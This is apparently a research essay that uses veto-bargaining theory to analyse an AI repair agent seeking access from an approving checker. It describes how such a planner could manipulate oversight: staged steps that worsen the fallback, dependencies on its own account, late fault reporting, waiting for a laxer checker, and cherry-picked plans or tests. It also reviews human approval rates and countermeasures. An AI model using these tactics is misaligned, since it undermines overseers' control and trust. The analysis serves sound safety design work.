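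A simple script avoids both problems because it can't be persuaded and has no use for access. The script that restores last week's configuration leaves the planner 4 units of leverage, one more than the older model's restart. The script is therefore the better fallback if the planner can expect to get more than one unit of access from the older model, provided the planner hasn't already altered the system that the fallback takes over.

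## When the planner can change the default

A fallback has to work with whatever the planner has left behind. So far r has stayed fixed while the planner and the checker deal with each other. But most repairs take several steps, and an approved step can change what follows a later refusal in at least five ways:

- It leaves work half done. If the agent has moved some orders to a new database and then stops, staff have to reconcile the two.
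- It removes an alternative. Deleting last week's configuration disables the script that would have restored it.
- It creates a dependency. If the agent rewrites the restart procedure so that only its own account can run it, nobody can restart the service without the agent.
- It uses up the time left. A two-hour diagnosis that starts at 6 a.m. can leave the engineer too little time before a 9 a.m. sale.
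- It becomes the new status quo. Access meant for one night stays in force until somebody removes it.

An agent might do any of these things innocently, because that is the natural order of the work, but the effect on r is the same.

A planner can also use up time by reporting a fault late, which gives the checker no chance to refuse the delay. A separate monitor that reports faults straight to the checker would prevent this.

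### Approving a repair one step at a time

Suppose a refusal puts up the holding page, so r = 0, with B = 100 and c = 10 as before. The planner first proposes sending new orders to a fresh database. This step is worth 30 on its own, because some customers can buy again. But it also lowers the next default from 0 to −50, since stopping there would leave the company's orders in two places.

The planner then proposes the rest of the repair and can now ask for (100 + 50)/10 = 15 units of access instead of 10. With 15 units, the repair is worth −50 to the checker, the same as refusing it, and the 30 from the first step brings the checker's total to −20. If the checker had refused the first step, the planner would have proposed the whole repair with 10 units, and the checker would have ended up with 0.

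A short-sighted checker approves the first step because 30 is more than 0. A foresighted checker expects to lose 50 in the next round, so it demands more than 50 for the step. The losses grow if the planner can repeat the step. After three steps, the default is −150, the planner can ask for 25 units, and the short-sighted checker's total is −60.

The checker needs to know something about the planner to look ahead. If the planner wants only 12 units, it asks for 12 in the second round, and the checker ends up with 30 + 100 − 120 = 10. The checker should then approve the first step, even though it lowers the default by more than 30.

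A checker that can't predict the planner could judge each step as if the agent would never act again. The first step is then worth 30 − 50 = −20, so the checker refuses it. If the checker values these outcomes correctly, approved steps can't leave it worse off than the original default would. But it will also refuse any good plan that has to pass through a bad stage, such as Romer and Rosenthal's bridge replacement. A department that could get separate approval for the demolition would then face voters who had no bridge.

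Another solution is to approve both steps as one package, which is worth 130 − 10e to the checker:

| How the checker decides | Access the planner gets | Checker's total |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, short-sighted | 15 | −20 |
| One step at a time, foresighted | 10 | 0 |
| Both steps together | 13 | 0 |

The package also gives the planner more than it would get if a foresighted checker reviewed each step. The first step is useful as long as the planner can't exploit it later, and the package prevents this by stopping the planner from raising its request halfway. This works only if the system holds the agent to the approved plan.

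Access that merely persists doesn't increase the planner's leverage in this way. Suppose the older model's restart is worth 70, so the planner gets 3 units on the first night and keeps them. On the next night, those units do the same harm whether the checker approves or refuses, so the gap between the clean repair and the default is still 30. The planner therefore gets another 3 units each night and has 30 after ten nights.

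### Why a chance to reconsider can weaken or strengthen a setter

Political economists have studied cases where each approved policy becomes the next default. *Running against the status quo* (Ingberman, 1985) covers such cases in referendums with short-sighted voters. Two later results about voters who look ahead seem to contradict each other.

Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found that a setter who can reopen an agreement does no better than one who makes a single offer, and often does worse. In their example, a setter and two voters divide ten dollars, in whole dollars, by majority vote. The default gives the setter 3, the first voter 3 and the second voter 4. With a single offer, the setter proposes 7 for itself, 3 for the first voter and 0 for the second. The first voter approves because it loses nothing.

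If the setter will probably get another chance to propose, the first voter rejects a split of 7, 3 and 0. Once that split is the default, the second voter has nothing to lose and will approve a proposal that gives the setter all ten dollars. The first voter therefore has to protect the second voter's share to keep its own. The best the setter can get is 4, with 3 for each voter, even though neither voter cares about fairness.

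The other result comes from *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study mentioned earlier. It shows that the setter gets its favourite outcome from any starting default if there are enough rounds and if, for every outcome except that favourite, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. The number of rounds is fixed, and everyone knows it in advance. The result holds even though the voters look ahead and the setter can't commit to future proposals.

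Their example has four policies and three voters, and the setter does not vote:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The default is z. With one round, the setter can get only y, because a majority prefers z to both w and x. With two rounds it gets x, and with three it gets w, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

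In the three-round game, the setter can propose y, then x, then w. In the first round, the voters know that approving y will eventually lead to w, and that refusing it will lead to x because the setter would still have two rounds. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they approve. In each later round they again choose between w and x, never z, as the final outcome, and they approve each time.

With no last round, the setter gets only y from the same starting point. Voters know that if they approved x, the setter would then replace it with w, so approving x amounts to approving w. They prefer z to w, so they reject x. They approve y because a majority would block any later move from y to w.

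The two results therefore differ mainly because of the deadline. In the last round, the setter can offer x and the voters can trust that it will stay x, since no time remains to change it. Without a deadline, the voters don't have that assurance. Ali and colleagues proved that, when there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, a setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one as with unlimited rounds. They point out that a setter may therefore gain from creating a "crisis" that imposes a deadline.

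The condition on preferences is easier to meet when proposals cover several issues at once. It almost always holds in the standard spatial model with at least three policy dimensions, and it also holds whenever the setter can include transfers from one voter to others. If three AI checkers with different priorities decided by majority vote, a planner might be able to play them off against each other by including several kinds of change in its proposals.

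### When every veto holder must agree

Neither result carries over to a single checker with stable preferences. Suppose the planner first proposes its favourite among the outcomes the checker would accept, and later proposes something it likes even more. The checker will approve the second proposal only if it is at least as good for the checker as the first, which was at least as good as the original default. The checker would therefore have accepted the second proposal at the start, so the planner could have proposed it then. More rounds don't help the planner, with or without a deadline, and the outcome is the same as in the setter model.

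The same argument applies to several veto holders who must all agree. Among three voters, a majority can prefer w to x, x to y, y to z, and z to w, because the majority need not be the same two people each time. Unanimous preferences can't form such a cycle. *Dynamic Bargaining and Stability with Veto Players* (Anesi and Duggan, 2016) uses this fact to show that when a change requires the consent of all veto holders and nothing more, an outcome lasts if and only if no alternative is better for all of them.

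In the ten-dollar example, the setter could not move the default if both voters had to consent. The voters already have $3 and $4, and any extra dollar for the setter would have to come from one of them. That voter could refuse, so the voters would not need to protect each other.

Mixed rules are harder to analyse. Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, studied three players, only one with a permanent veto, who repeatedly divide a budget. The veto player can't always take everything, because the other two protect each other from losses if they are patient and start with large enough shares.

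A single checker's protection depends on the checker judging each proposal by the state it would leave the system in, which the short-sighted checker in the two-step example failed to do. It also depends on the original default remaining in place if the checker refuses every proposal, which doesn't happen if the planner reports faults late.

### Waiting for a different checker

The checker may also change between proposals, for instance when a company replaces the checking model or an engineer's shift ends. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016) found that a proposer may then seek less now to keep the default bad for the next veto holder.

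On the earlier line that measures how much access the agent has, the default is −4, the planner wants 10, and the checker wants 0. The planner can get 4 tonight. Tomorrow a more permissive checker that wants 3 will take over, and whatever it accepts will last ten nights.

If the planner takes 4 tonight, the new checker will refuse anything higher, so the planner stays at 4. If the planner leaves the default at −4, the new checker will accept 10, because 10 is no further than −4 from the checker's preferred level of 3. By waiting, the planner gives up 8 units of access tonight and gains 6 on each of the next ten nights. It therefore proposes nothing tonight, and the service runs with too little access.

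The British House of Lords provides a human example. In 1969 some left-wing Labour members who wanted to abolish the chamber helped defeat their own government's plan to reform it. Their leader, Michael Foot, feared that a partial reform would make the Lords more legitimate and help it last.

Foresight can hurt a checker here. Suppose the second arrangement lasts only one night. A short-sighted checker accepts 4 tonight, the access stays at 4, and the checker loses 8 over the two nights. A foresighted checker knows that if it refuses tonight's proposal, it will lose 4 tonight and 10 tomorrow, so it will accept any total loss up to 14. The planner therefore asks for 7 on both nights, and the checker accepts, losing 14 instead of 8. Buisseret and Bernhardt likewise found that a foresighted veto holder may accept a policy that is worse for it today than the default, and may end up worse off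 than if it had been short-sighted.

A planner that expects someone else to take over can also affect what they do by choosing which problem to leave them. Chen and Eraslan (2015), in *Dynamic Agenda Setting*, modelled two parties that each have time to settle only one issue. The first party sometimes deals with a less pressing issue, so that the second will spend its turn on the one the first cares about most. Both would be better off if the first party dealt with the most pressing issue itself. A party that keeps the same power in both periods has no reason to do this. A repair agent might have such a reason near the end of a shift, when an engineer is about to take over and will start with the worst remaining fault.

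### Which baseline to measure against

Researchers who study side effects have faced a similar question. They want an agent to finish its task without needless changes to the world, so they penalize it according to how far the world ends up from some baseline. In work first posted in 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind examined how the choice of baseline affects the agent's behavior.

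The simplest baseline is the starting state. But the world also changes for reasons other than the agent's actions, and an agent penalized for every change from that state has a reason to prevent those changes too. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent may take the sushi away to keep the person from eating it.

A second baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline removes the reason to interfere with the sushi, but it can make the agent undo its own good work. If the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, it may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

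The third baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes an unbroken vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back. However, the baseline changes with every action. The designer must penalize a harmful step when the agent takes it, including for any harm that appears later, because the next baseline will already include the damage.

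In the two-step repair, a checker that measures the second proposal against inaction from now starts from −50 and accepts 15 units. A checker that measures the whole repair against inaction from the start requires a total of at least 0, which limits the planner to 13. But if the planner asks for 14 anyway, the checker does worse by refusing (−20) than by accepting (−10). Like the margins discussed earlier, measuring from the start helps the checker only if the planner adjusts to it.

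Later work moved from comparing states to comparing what an agent could still do. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed penalizing actions that change the agent's ability to pursue other goals, compared with doing nothing at that moment. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, counting only those that would also have been achievable under a baseline policy. This would discourage an agent from deleting the old configuration if a future task might need it, but a designer still has to choose the baseline policy.

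### Returning to an earlier state

A system can try to reverse a change instead of penalizing it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that saves an agent's files and its context, the text the model works from, before each decision. The agent can return both to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, with a note about what went wrong.

They tested it on 82 long engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. When the agent submitted its work, a program checked the requirements in order and described the first one that failed. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row had failed the same requirement. With two OpenAI models, these were the average success rates over three runs:

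| What the agent could do after a failed check | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety review of each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Rewinding did best with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting could be due to chance. In one task, the agent had to repair a software library without changing six deliberately damaged test files, but a wrong setting overwrote them. The agent that continued could not recreate the files exactly. The one that restarted recovered them each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed on all 26 restarts. The agent that rewound returned to just before the mistake, kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

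The most useful comparison for a designer choosing a default starts both agents from the same bad state. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 failed runs and let the agent try again from each. It finished the task in 8% of cases when it could only continue and in 30% when it could rewind. Many runs were evidently stuck because of what earlier steps had done to the files or the context.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When GPT-5.4's context went back to the checkpoint but its files did not, its success rate was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when it continued without restoring either. The agent was working from a record that no longer matched its files. A fallback model that takes over a half-finished repair with out-of-date logs could have the same problem.

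In this study, the system rewound after failed task checks, not after safety vetoes. Only the safety review could veto an action, and after a veto the agent had to work around the block from its current state. The reviewer was also a small model whose unreadable answers counted as vetoes. No version of the system combined vetoes with rewinding, so the safety review's poor results with GPT-5.4 don't show that the two work badly together.

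In the two-step repair, a reliable rewind would limit the planner's gain. Suppose the checker can refuse the second step and undo the first, giving up the 30 points and losing 5 to delay. The checker's total after refusing is then −5 instead of −20, and the planner can ask for at most (130 + 5)/10 = 13.5 units instead of 15. The checker, or a rule outside the planner, would have to control the rewind, whereas in AgentRewind the agent itself decides when to go back and how far.

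AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes to programs running elsewhere. In the repair example, customers may have paid for orders after the first step, and restoring the old files would not refund them. If the agent has already obtained administrator rights from a cloud provider, the planner keeps those rights even after the rewind restores the company's old service.

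## When the veto holder cannot judge the proposal, or the planner cannot predict the veto

In most of the examples so far, the planner knows what the checker will accept, and the checker understands what it is approving. If the planner can't predict whether a plan will be accepted, it has to consider how a refusal would affect it, and if the checker can't judge the plan, it has to consider why the planner chose to propose it.

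### A planner that has to guess

In the running example, suppose the planner knows B and c but not r. As far as it can tell, r could equally well be anything from −100 to 100, so the checker's limit could be anything from 0 to 20 units. The checker therefore approves a request for e units with probability 1 − e/20. Let d be what the planner gets after a refusal, measured in units of access. On average the planner gets

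e(1 − e/20) + d·e/20.

This is highest when 1 − e/10 + d/20 = 0, so the planner asks for

e = 10 + d/2.

| Planner's result after a refusal (d) | Request | Chance of approval | Planner's average | Checker's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 25 |
| −10 | 5 | 75% | 1.25 | 56.25 |
| −20 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100 |

As in the earlier bargaining example, a planner that knew the limit would ask for exactly that much in all three cases. A default that is bad for the planner therefore restrains it only when the planner can't predict the veto.

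Many defaults are bad for both sides. Suppose every possible default becomes 40 points worse for the checker, which moves its limit to somewhere between 4 and 24 units. The planner then asks for 12 + d/2 units, where d is the default's value to the planner. If d stays at 0, the planner asks for 12 units instead of 10. If the worse default also takes 4 units from the planner, the planner still asks for 10, and if it takes 10 units, the planner asks for only 7. The checker's loss raises the request and the planner's loss lowers it. The same two pressures made the effect of a better default unclear in Romer and Rosenthal's theory of uncertain turnout.

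A developer could lower d by deducting points in training whenever the checker refuses a plan. But this also gives the planner more reason to mislead the checker. Turning a refusal into an approval is worth 10 units to the planner in the first row of the table and 15 in the second.

### Why a checker might refuse good plans

In 1919 the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles. Some critics suspected that a clause committing member countries to help one another was really meant to move power from Congress to the president. Ali and colleagues use this case to introduce *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, in which a responder that can't fully evaluate a proposal has to ask why the proposer picked it.

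Their main example is the one described earlier, in which a policy x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder. x is random with an average of 1. Most policies are modest, and a few give the proposer a great deal. About 86% of them benefit both sides. The proposer sees eight policies and offers one. There is a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the offer, and the proposer doesn't know whether the responder can.

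A responder that can evaluate the policy accepts it if it is better than the default, but one that can't has no simple rule to follow. If it always approved, the proposer would offer its own favourite whenever that was worth at least a third more to the proposer than the best policy that benefits both. The responder would lose on average, so it should refuse. But if it always refused policies it couldn't evaluate, only policies that benefit both could pass. The proposer would then offer only those, and refusing would be a mistake.

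In the only equilibrium, a responder that can't evaluate the proposal approves it about 17% of the time. A harmful policy passes about 13% of the time and a beneficial one about 38%, so the proposer offers a harmful policy only if it would gain roughly three times as much from that policy as from a beneficial one. About 84% of proposals benefit both sides, but the responder accepts only about 34% of all proposals.

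The responder is rational to refuse so many good proposals because they help it only slightly, while the bad ones harm it a lot. When the proposer offers a beneficial policy, it chooses the one that gives the responder the least. For the responder to be indifferent between approving and refusing, the average harmful proposal must harm it about five times as much as the average good one helps it. Both players do much worse than in the earlier version, where the proposer offered only policies that benefit both. The proposer's average payoff falls from 1.47 to 0.58, and the responder's from 0.53 to 0.10.

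Giving the proposer more policies to choose from can make the outcome worse. If the responder can never evaluate a proposal and the proposer picks its favourite from K policies, that favourite is worth 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K to the proposer on average. This is 1.83 with three policies and 2.08 with four, so the responder should approve with three and refuse with four. If the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal, the two sides together lose more than half of the possible gains once there are four or more policies. As the number of policies grows, the approval rate falls towards 25%, although almost every proposal would benefit both sides.

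The same thing happens when the proposer searches for policies over time. In one version of the model, doubling the rate at which the proposer finds policies cuts its own payoff by 44% and the responder's by 35%. Being able to draft many repairs brings a planner closer to its full leverage when the checker understands every plan, but it may lead the checker to refuse good repairs when the checker often can't understand them.

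The default also affects how readily a responder should accept a proposal it can't evaluate. A responder that could never evaluate proposals would accept the proposer's favourite from as many as ten policies if refusing were worth −1 to it instead of 0. During an outage, a checker may therefore be right to approve a script it can't understand, even though it would refuse the same script on an ordinary night.

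Helping the veto holder understand more proposals benefits both sides up to a point. In the model, the planner doesn't behave better at first, but more of its proposals pass. Past a certain level of understanding, the veto holder approves everything it can't evaluate, and further improvement helps only the veto holder. Anthropic improved the classifier in Claude Code mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. In tests with deliberately harmful actions, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

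Even the proposer would gain if a lottery picked one of the eight policies instead of the proposer. The responder could then safely approve whenever it couldn't evaluate the result, and payoffs would average 0.90 for the proposer and 1.03 for the responder. A developer could have a program choose at random among a planner's drafts, but this would help only if the planner hadn't written them all to suit itself.

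### What people approve

The trap assumes a checker that wonders why it is seeing this particular plan. Many people who supervise coding agents seem not to, and they approve nearly everything. Anthropic's August 2026 figures fit this. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of plans. Only 13.6% of paid testers refused a planted dangerous command, while the product's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

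The 97% approval rate means little on its own. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. The planted commands are better evidence, because every tester should have refused them.

Anthropic's explanation is habit, which would account for the sharp fall in the catch rate over a long session. Interviews and surveys allow other explanations. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and not necessarily from greater trust in the agent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget. A reviewer may read all of five requests but will probably miss a bad one after approving three hundred, so asking more often can make oversight worse.

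Low stakes could also explain the result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and people might be more careful with their own systems. The testers also knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, so they may have concentrated on the coding task.

A survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to doubt this. In it, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Those who worked on safety-critical systems reported doing so more than others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to say they did this (70% compared with 43%). The answers are self-reported, and the survey can't show what caused the differences, but higher stakes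 evidently don't guarantee closer review.

Stopping to study a command also makes a developer lose track of other work, and most commands turn out to be harmless. In the same survey, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. Reviewing code carefully did not seem to make developers much more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

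Some prompts may also be too hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts typically show a command instead of its effects, and a short command can run a long script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), requests to approve single commands give people the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give them the most. Users may reject so many more plans because plans tell them more and because they lose little by rejecting one.

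People refuse more when they understand the request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. They refused a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time, but a call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12% of the time. The study differed from Anthropic's in the people, the tasks and the number of prompts, so plain language may account for only part of the difference in refusal rates.

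For a planner that wants a lot of access, the checker's catch rate can matter more than the default. Suppose the planner wants 20 units and the checker's limit is 10. The checker always approves a request for 10. If it notices an excessive request only 13.6% of the time and otherwise approves it, asking for 20 yields 17.3 units on average. Raising r from 0 to 70 would lower the checker's limit to 3 units, but the planner would still ask for 20. Even losing 50 units when refused would not deter it. With a catch rate of 89%, asking for 20 yields only 2.2 units on average, so the planner would ask for 10 instead, and the default would matter again.

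### Offering several plans

A designer who can't change the default could require the planner to offer a menu of options. Kartik and colleagues studied which menu a planner would choose to offer if it didn't know the checker's favourite point. Suppose the default is 0 and the planner's favourite point is 10 on the earlier line that measures access.

Suppose the planner offers everything from 0 to 10, then considers removing the options between 2 and 6. A checker whose favourite point is 3 would now choose 2, and one whose favourite is 5 would choose 6. Removing the options hurts the planner if checkers who would move down are more common than those who would move up. If lower favourite points are always more common than higher ones, the planner does best to offer the whole range, and every checker whose favourite point is in that range gets it. If higher ones are always more common and the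 planner values each unit equally, it does best to offer only 10.

In many cases between these two, the best menu runs from some minimum up to 10. With a minimum of 4, a checker whose favourite point is below 2 refuses, one between 2 and 4 takes 4, and one above 4 picks its favourite point. Uncertainty makes the planner concede more. If it knew that the checker's favourite point was 3, it would offer only 6, but if 3 is the most common of many possible favourite points, the best menu of this kind starts below 6. A planner that expects the checker to agree with it offers less choice, because it sees less risk of a veto.

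These menus work because the checker understands every option. If it may understand none of them, a menu can backfire. Suppose the proposer in the example from *The Cherry-Picking Trap* must offer two of its policies. A responder that can't tell them apart picks one at random if it accepts. When the responder can never evaluate anything, the menu helps, because the responder gets the proposer's second choice half the time. It can then accept with up to six candidates instead of three.

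A menu lets the proposer satisfy an informed responder and still exploit an uninformed one. The proposer can include one good policy and fill the rest of the menu with policies that benefit only itself. With eight candidates and a one-in-four chance that the responder can evaluate the menu, the responder therefore refuses every menu it can't evaluate, and the approval rate falls from about 34% to about 25%.

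When there are many candidates, an uninformed responder will accept only if the menu includes at least 37% of them. The 37% that the proposer likes best are worth 2 on average to the proposer, and so 0 to the responder. A planner with a hundred drafts would have to show at least 37, which few checkers could read. Even so, the responder was better off with two options than with one at every size Ali and colleagues calculated, because it could take the good policy when it could evaluate the menu.

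### A second planner

A second planner's offer can replace the default as the limit on what the first planner can ask for. Suppose planner A can write a clean repair worth 100 to the checker, planner B can write one worth 90, and r is 0. Without B, A asks for 10 units. If the checker can choose between their plans, and each planner benefits only if the checker picks its own, A must leave the checker at least 90 and can ask for only 1 unit. If B's best repair is worth only 20, A can ask for 8.

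*Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) proves a general version of this. When the proposers know each other's options, the decision-maker gets an outcome at least as good as the second-best proposer's best option. A second proposer therefore adds little if it is much weaker than the first. When the proposers don't know each other's options, and they differ in skill or their interests are linked to the decision-maker's, there may be an equilibrium in which they all propose what is worst for the decision-maker.

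The model assumes that a proposer gets nothing when another proposer wins. But two copies of the same planner might both value access no matter which copy obtains it. Neither would then have a reason to ask for less, which fits Eavey's finding about duplicate proposers.

Planners with different faults should do better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes conditions under which a user can do as well with several misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model. None of the models has to share the user's goals closely. It may be enough, for example, that each model's goals differ from the user's in a different random direction, so that the errors cancel out. But *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each provider must offer the same model to a varied group of users, there can be equilibria in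 which the models give users no useful information.

### Refusing some acceptable plans

A checker can also commit to a stricter rule before the planner makes its proposal. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies an agent that examines a fixed number of options and shows one to a principal, who can only accept or refuse it. The paper proves that the principal can always set a minimum acceptable value that secures, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining all the options itself. This holds however much the agent's interests differ from the principal's.

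Suppose a planner has eight drafts, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the checker, and r is 0. The checker's average result depends on its rule and on what the planner wants:

| Rule | Planner's preferences are unrelated to the checker's | Planner prefers whatever is worst for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any draft | 50 | 11 |
| Accept only drafts worth at least 70 | 80 | 75 |
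| Checker sees all eight and picks | 89 | 89 |

With a minimum of 70, the checker refuses only about 6% of the time, when none of the eight drafts reaches 70. To set this minimum, the checker needs to know how many drafts the planner examined and how their values usually vary, but not what the planner wants.

The checker needs to be able to tell what a plan is worth. When it often can't, it can still gain by committing to approve fewer of the plans it doesn't understand than it otherwise would, which makes harmful plans less worth proposing. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* shows that this commitment always benefits the checker if it would otherwise approve plans it doesn't understand only some of the time.

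A bad default makes the rule harder to keep, as it does with the fairness margins discussed earlier. A person facing an outage may well accept a draft worth 60, and a planner that predicts this has no reason to offer more. A fixed program can keep to its minimum even when the default is an outage.

People given the chance to commit in advance mostly decline it. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with almost 60% among participants who had no rules and decided on every action. In the group with rules, most of the excessive actions went ahead because a participant approved them when asked. The two groups saw different sets of prompts, so the study can't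 show why those with rules were more lenient.

### When the planner chooses the evidence

A planner usually also makes the case for its plan. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), the proposer designs a test whose result the veto holder sees. Neither side knows at the start what would be best for the veto holder. The proposer can make the test as detailed or as vague as it likes, but can't falsify the result.

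On the same line as before, the default is at 0 and the planner's favourite point is at 10. Suppose each side's loss is the square of the distance from its favourite point. The checker's favourite point might be anywhere from −10 to 10, where a negative number means the agent should have less access than it has now. The average is 0, so without further evidence the checker refuses any increase.

The planner's best test reveals only whether the checker's favourite point is above −3.3. Two thirds of the time it is, which raises the average estimate of that point to 3.3, and the checker will accept a proposal at twice that, or 6.7. If the checker learned its favourite point exactly, it would accept 6.7 only when that point was above 3.3, which is one third of the time. The vague test therefore doubles the chance of approval. Even though the test is honest, the checker is no better off on average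 than if it refused everything.

The planner doesn't always need a test. If the checker's favourite point could be anywhere from 0 to 10, the average would be 5 and the checker would accept 10 without evidence. Kim and colleagues find that persuasion helps the proposer most when the two sides expect to disagree.

This result depends on the proposer committing to a test and reporting the outcome truthfully. If the planner already knew the answer and just told the checker that it needed more access, the checker would have no reason to believe it, because the planner would say so whether or not it was true. Software that runs a test and sends the result straight to the checker solves that problem for the planner. But if the planner also picks the test, it can choose one that reveals just enough to get its plan approved. The company can prevent this by having the checker, or someone else outside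 the planner's control, decide which tests to run.
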